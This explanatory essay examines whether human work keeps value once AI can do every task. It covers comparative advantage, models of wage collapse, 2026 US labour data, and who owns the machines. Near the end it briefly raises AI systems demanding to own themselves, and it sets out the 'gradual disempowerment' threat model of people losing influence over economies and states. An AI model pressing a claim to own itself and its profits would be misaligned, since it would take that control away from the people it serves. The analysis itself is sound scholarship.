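In a market, someone who is worse than a rival at every task can still sell the rival some work, and both can gain from the deal. The weaker side therefore need not disappear. Competing species, such as red and grey squirrels, can't make such deals, and the weaker one disappears under competitive exclusion. How well humans live as the weaker side depends on what their work is worth once machines can do the same work.

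### Comparative advantage

The English economist David Ricardo set out the principle in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other tasks to do it than someone else would. Suppose that one person and one AI system can both produce designs and letters:

| | Designs per hour | Letters per hour | Designs given up per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
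| AI system | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI system is better at both designing and writing letters, but the person has a comparative advantage in letters. If the person spends an hour writing ten letters instead of making one design, the AI system can write ten fewer letters and use the 15 minutes saved to make five more designs. Together they produce four more designs and the same number of letters. If the AI system's owner gives the person three designs in exchange for the letters, the person ends up with three designs instead of one, and the owner gains two.

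In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) used this principle to argue that people could still have work even if AI beat them at every task. In his example, one unit of computing power could provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, five times as much as a human doctor, or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using a fifth of the unit to match the doctor's $200 of care would mean giving up $400 of engineering, so it makes sense to let the doctor see the patient. Smith added that a society made rich by AI could pay people very well for such work.

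He thought this outcome was possible but not guaranteed. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed a condition that many readers had missed, which is that something has to limit the amount of AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would meet this condition because people don't need chips to work, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too.

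Smith also argued that his conclusion would hold even if computing became cheaper, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI. He is right that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, but their pay could fall far. If chips became so plentiful that another unit of computing power was worth only $100 in any remaining use, matching the doctor's care would cost $20, and few patients would pay a human more than that. His optimism depends on valuable new uses appearing as fast as new chips.

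The software engineer Steve Newman replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith's model depends on simplifying assumptions that do not hold for strong AI. The letters example assumes that dealing with another party takes no time. If the AI system had to spend 20 minutes explaining and correcting the ten letters, it would save time by writing them itself in 15, and the person would have nothing to sell.

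### How low wages could fall

Ricardo's principle shows that both sides can do better by trading than by not trading, but not that the weaker side earns enough to live on. In the table, the person would accept no less than one design an hour, because they could make that many alone, and the owner would give no more than five. Neither amount is necessarily enough to buy a day's food. The lower limit also assumes that the person still has the land and tools to work alone.

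Suppose the owner can run unlimited copies of the AI system for $2 an hour each. A copy does an hour of the person's letter-writing in 15 minutes, so no employer has a reason to pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work would earn $4, not much above the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Machines might make many goods cheaper, but they could also raise the price of land and energy.

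Matthew Barnett made the best-known case for such a collapse in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as technology that can replace workers in every task, including physical ones. This goes further than Hawking's full artificial intelligence, which only has to match mental abilities. Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output. With exponents chosen here for illustration, it is

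output = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × N^0.1,

where L is labour by people and AI, K is capital such as factories and roads, N is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AI multiplies the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 84 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, they fall by only 37 per cent, because land is still fixed. A 58 per cent improvement in technology would cancel even that.

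Barnett accepts that wages could therefore rise for many years after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once improvement slows, adding more AI workers pushes wages down. In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because some workers starve and the shortage of labour pushes wages back up. AI workers remove that floor because they can keep working for the cost of running them. Barnett's formula shows how wages could fall below subsistence, but the probabilities he gives, one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, are his own guesses.

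Horses have already lost a similar competition with machines. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways arrived, and fell below two million by 1924 as motor vehicles spread. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about three million in 1960. Clark points out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that wage no longer covered the cost of feed. Smith puts more weight on the cost of stabling horses in cities and paying people to look after them. On either account, horses lost their jobs even though they kept a comparative advantage in pulling things. Horse numbers were still rising in 1863, when Samuel Butler suggested that humans might live comfortably under machines, as horses did under humans.

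But unlike horses, which had no say in whether people bred them, a person whose work becomes worthless may still have savings, a pension and political rights.

### Scarce computing power and a human touch

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo is more hopeful about wages than Barnett is. In his model, AI can do any kind of work, but each kind takes a certain amount of computing power. People's pay can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Machines eventually take part in all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. People may keep some other jobs, such as those in hospitality or live performance, because automating them isn't worth the computing power.

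Restrepo nevertheless proves that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before AGI, they would produce, on average, the old wage. If they had earned less than that in the AI economy, the move would increase total output. But a competitive market already maximizes output, so the average wage in the AI economy can't be lower than the old one.

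The proof fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would need them too and the AI economy might bid up their price. Restrepo acknowledges this exception, which is close to the case Barnett describes, but expects AI to help expand the supply of both. His result also concerns average pay, and pay for a particular skill can drop suddenly when machines take over the last task that only people with that skill could do.

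However high wages are, labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. In Restrepo's model, that share can't exceed

human computing power / (human + machine computing power).

He cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. On these figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times as much computing power as the machines. Computers would catch up after 16 to 23 doublings, or 24 to 34 years if their power doubles every 18 months, as Hawking assumed. Once machines have a thousand times as much computing power as people, labour gets at most 0.1 per cent of income.

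A small share of a very large total can still be a good wage. If labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent while output grew a hundredfold, total wages would rise by two-thirds and income from property would grow almost 250-fold. People could become better paid but far less important to the economy. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

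Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can always make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse a superhuman medical team for a sick child because it lacked that touch, and few would. But some customers specifically want a person. Chess fans follow human champions although programs play far better, and more computing power can't make a program human. The limit on wages doesn't apply to such work. It's hard to know how many people this work could support, since the customers also need an income. Americans still keep several million horses, mostly for riding and sport, but far fewer than when horses ploughed the fields.

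### Jobs and pay in late 2026

Current figures can show whether people have begun to lose work to AI, but not what would happen if AI could do every job, because today's AI can't. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a government working paper, gives 18 per cent for the previous winter, or 32 per cent when larger firms count for more. Only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs because of AI.

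The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

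The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this caution, because the decline began only five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies could have replaced staff with AI. Evidence about beginners points more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the share of job advertisements that were entry-level was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study that found an employment shortfall of about 19 per cent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations.

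Layoffs have been much less dramatic. Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, attributes 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, compares this with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. Faisal notes that the bank hasn't shown how it counts. Even if the count is right, AI accounts for only about 5,000 of the economy's roughly 1.6 million layoffs a month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the damage is concentrated in a few fields, including marketing, graphic design and customer service. Goldman expects slow hiring and firing to last another year, according to Lichtenberg.

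AI may be affecting pay rather than employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The effect on wages was concentrated among the lowest earners, especially service workers, and was absent among top earners. This is a strange pattern for a technology used so heavily in offices, so something else may have held down low wages after 2023.

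The latest monthly figures are mixed. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both fields that AI supposedly threatens. In November, total employment fell by 6,000, though analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment also fell, to 4.0 per cent, but Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that this was because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year.

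In both Barnett's and Restrepo's accounts, wages can hold up or rise while some tasks still require people, so low unemployment doesn't refute either account or guarantee a healthy labour market later.

### Who owns the machines

In 2015, a Reddit user asked Hawking whether people would always find or create more work. Hawking didn't say, but considered a world where people have lost the competition for work entirely. He said machines could bring people either luxury or poverty. If machines produce everything people need, he replied, as Tegmark records, the outcome "will depend on how things are distributed".

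In 2014 Hawking said that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". His 2015 answer qualifies this by allowing that people could lose the competition and still live well. If machines do all work more cheaply, people can't live by selling their labour, but laws on property and taxation determine whether they have something else to live on.

Sharing the wealth needn't cost the owners much. If output grew a hundredfold, a tax of 1 per cent would raise as much as the whole economy produces now. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people also have other sources of income, such as investments. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Investments help only those who have them, and the richest tenth of American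 households hold close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares. Most of the world's people live in countries without a leading AI company, and their governments can't easily tax a foreign one.

Smith also worries that AI systems might one day successfully demand to own themselves. Their profits would then no longer go to people by default, and sharing them would depend on whether people could still tax the machines.

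### Gradual disempowerment

Redistribution works only as long as governments have a reason to look after people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove much of that reason even if no machine attacks anyone or disobeys instructions. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because these institutions can't run without people.

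Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. Consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of US output, and workers' pay equals about 60 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that abuses its people risks losing revenue, and its police may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a destructive ideology depends on people to spread it, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

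If AI takes over this work, each of these protections weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which are often less attentive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Companies and governments that insist on human involvement would lose ground to those that don't. The process could also reinforce itself, as companies that grow rich on AI pay for lobbying and advertising that win them more freedom to replace people.

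Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on. Relative disempowerment matches two of the meanings of "superseded" in Hawking's sentence, unimportance and loss of control, while absolute disempowerment could end in extinction.

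Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who notice the problem would only move it by using one institution to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens who live on state payments depend on the government, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. The government then has economic power over them, and they have only their votes to rely on.

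Votes may protect people whose work is no longer needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a national fund. Strong institutions can evidently survive a source of wealth that needs few workers. But workers have a reason to support pensioners because they expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army. Neither example shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

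*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, raises a different objection, that both scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Strikes, elections or a financial crash could interrupt that progress, and people losing their jobs would have strong reason to try. The objection is strongest in the early stages, when companies and governments still need those people.

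Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if AI systems serve them faithfully, because every system could do what its own user asks while the combined result is one that nobody wanted. A manager who lets an AI choose suppliers gets better suppliers, and has no reason to ask it to preserve human influence over the economy. Warnings from AI would help people see the danger, but people would still have to agree to give up some of AI's advantages and trust one another to do so.

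Much of this process would not show up in employment figures, because a company could keep all its staff while its managers approved whatever the AI recommended. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking what share of major company decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.
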